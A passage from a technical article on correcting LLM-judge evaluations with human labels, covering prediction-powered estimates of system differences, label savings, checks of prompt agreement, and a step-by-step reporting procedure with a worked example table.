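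Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the prediction-powered method directly to the difference between two systems. Both systems answer the same inputs, and people rate both outputs for some of them. Let $D^Y$ be the human score for the first system's output minus that for the second's, and $D^F$ the same difference in judge scores. Then

$$\hat\delta = \bar{D}^Y_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\,(\bar{D}^F_{\text{unlab}} - \bar{D}^F_{\text{lab}})$$

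Suppose people rate the first system 0.30 points higher than the second, on average, on the labelled inputs. The judge rates it 0.50 higher on those inputs and 0.40 higher on the unlabelled ones. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimated difference is $0.30 + 0.5 \times (0.40 - 0.50) = 0.25$. If the judge adds a constant to every score of one system, the difference between its average scores for the two systems shifts by the same amount on both sets of inputs, so the estimate doesn't change.

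When there are many more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction equal to the squared Pearson correlation between $D^Y$ and $D^F$. With a correlation of 0.4, the reduction is 16%, so 84 labelled inputs give the same precision as 100 would without the judge. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of 0.71. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the average of this fraction over all pairs of systems.

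The same rule applies to estimating one system's average, except that it uses the per-candidate correlation instead of the correlation between differences. In the 2023 summarization study, GPT-4's Spearman correlations for coherence varied so much between systems that, if the Pearson values were similar, using GPT-4 would save about a third of the labels on one system and almost none on another.

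Gao and colleagues calculated the ratio for 25 to 35 automatic scorers on each of six WMT translation datasets from 2022 to 2024. The best ratios were 0.155 for English to German in 2022 and 0.135 for English to Russian, both from versions of the trained metric MetricX, so even the best scorer replaced only about one human label in seven. Most of the scorers are metrics rather than LLM judges, and a current judge might do better.

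A scorer that ranks systems well doesn't necessarily save many labels. On the English–German data, COMET-20 had the highest soft pairwise accuracy, 0.848, but only the tenth-best saving ratio, 0.091. The ratio depends on how well the scorer tracks differences on individual inputs.

The main benefit of prediction-powered inference may be valid confidence intervals rather than lower cost. Intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, the GPT-4 judge, were very narrow but contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time instead of 95%. Prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human labels alone.

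However, the standard test is risky with very small samples. In simulations with 20 labelled inputs and no true difference, it found a significant difference up to 12.3% of the time instead of 5%. A permutation test, which uses random swapping as soft pairwise accuracy does, stayed close to 5%. Gao and colleagues also recommend having both systems answer the same inputs. Using different inputs more than doubled the variance on the 2022 data and raised it by 11% to 33% on the later datasets.

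### Agreement between two prompts

All these methods need human labels for each system. In the 2023 summarization study, Shen and colleagues suggested a warning sign that needs none. The judge scores a system's outputs with both the reason-then-score prompt and the multiple-choice prompt, and the evaluator correlates the two sets of scores. If the correlation is low, the judge is probably unreliable on that system, and people should rate the system's outputs.

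The idea is more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. Suppose each prompt's scores have a variance of 1, which comes from true quality, errors the two prompts share, and errors specific to each prompt.

| | Quality | Shared errors | Separate errors | Correlation between prompts | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
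| Second system | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Scores from the two prompts correlate equally well on both systems, but the judge is far more accurate on the first. Under this model, a judge's correlation with quality can't exceed the square root of the correlation between prompts. If the prompts' scores correlate at 0.25, neither prompt's scores can correlate with quality at more than 0.50. But a high correlation between prompts doesn't set a lower limit on the judge's correlation with quality.

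In Shen and colleagues' own data, agreement between the two prompts was not a useful guide to how well the judge agreed with the experts on each system's relevance scores. Shared errors would explain this, since the same model answers both prompts and interprets relevance the same way each time.

The indicator also can't detect the problem with A and B, because a judge that is stricter with A under both prompts will still give scores that agree. Comparing prompts is therefore a reasonable way to decide which systems people should rate first, but it can't justify skipping the human ratings.

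### From labels to a report

1. Choose the decision. The corrections repair averages, so they help with ranking systems or choosing between two. They don't change any single verdict. Someone filtering one system's outputs needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on that system, and if those are poor, a different judge or human review.

2. Sample labels from every system and dimension. Draw inputs at random from the ones the decision concerns, and have people rate all the systems' outputs for the same inputs, without knowing which system wrote which. Don't select outputs by their judge scores, because PPI++ in its usual form assumes a random sample.

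3. Estimate how many labels are needed. A pilot of about 50 inputs gives a rough value for the variance $s^2$ of the human differences and for their correlation $\rho$ with the judge's differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, the number of inputs is about

$$m = \frac{7.84\, s^2 (1-\rho^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If exactly one of A and B is correct on 25% of inputs, $s^2$ is 0.2475, and detecting their five-point difference takes about 780 labelled inputs without the judge. If the judge's errors on the two systems are unrelated, $\rho^2$ is 0.28, and using the judge reduces this to about 560. Labelling 560 inputs for ten systems on four dimensions would take 22,400 ratings, so it may be better to label a small sample for every system and use the remaining ratings on the pairs that matter to the decision.

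4. Test for variation. For graded scores, compare the per-candidate correlations with a heterogeneity test and the average errors with a measure such as SysDep. For a yes/no judge, compare sensitivity and specificity between systems, each with an interval. A non-significant result is reassuring only if the interval rules out a difference that would change the decision.

5. Correct the scores or fall back on human ratings. PPI++ with each system's own labels is a sensible default. Shared Rogan-Gladen calibration is defensible only if $J$ is high and narrow intervals show that the error rates are nearly equal. If the judge's correlation with the human labels is below about 0.3, it saves less than a tenth of them, and using the human ratings alone is simpler. If nobody can label a new system's outputs, its place in the ranking is provisional.

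6. Report the raw and the corrected results. Fiedler's checklist asks for the correction used, whether systems shared calibration labels, the number of labels, the judge's error rates on each system, and what sources of chance the intervals cover. A bootstrap over inputs can produce the intervals if it resamples the labelled and unlabelled ones separately.

For A and B, a report on one dimension might look like this, with 95% margins of error.

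| Factual correctness | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs labelled by people | 400 | 400 | Same inputs |
| Inputs scored only by the judge | 5,000 | 5,000 | Same inputs |
| Judge's approval rate | 0.66 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | -0.09 ± 0.02 |
| Per-candidate correlation | 0.59 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.06 | -0.01 ± 0.09 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | -0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Specificity | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | +0.20 ± 0.11 |
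| $J$ | 0.70 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | +0.10 ± 0.12 |
| Share correct, PPI++ | 0.80 ± 0.03 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | +0.05 ± 0.04 |

The sensitivity and specificity rows show that A and B cannot share a calibration, which the row for $J$ alone would not show. A is ahead in the last row, but its lead could be as small as one point, so a team that already runs B might reasonably label more inputs before switching.
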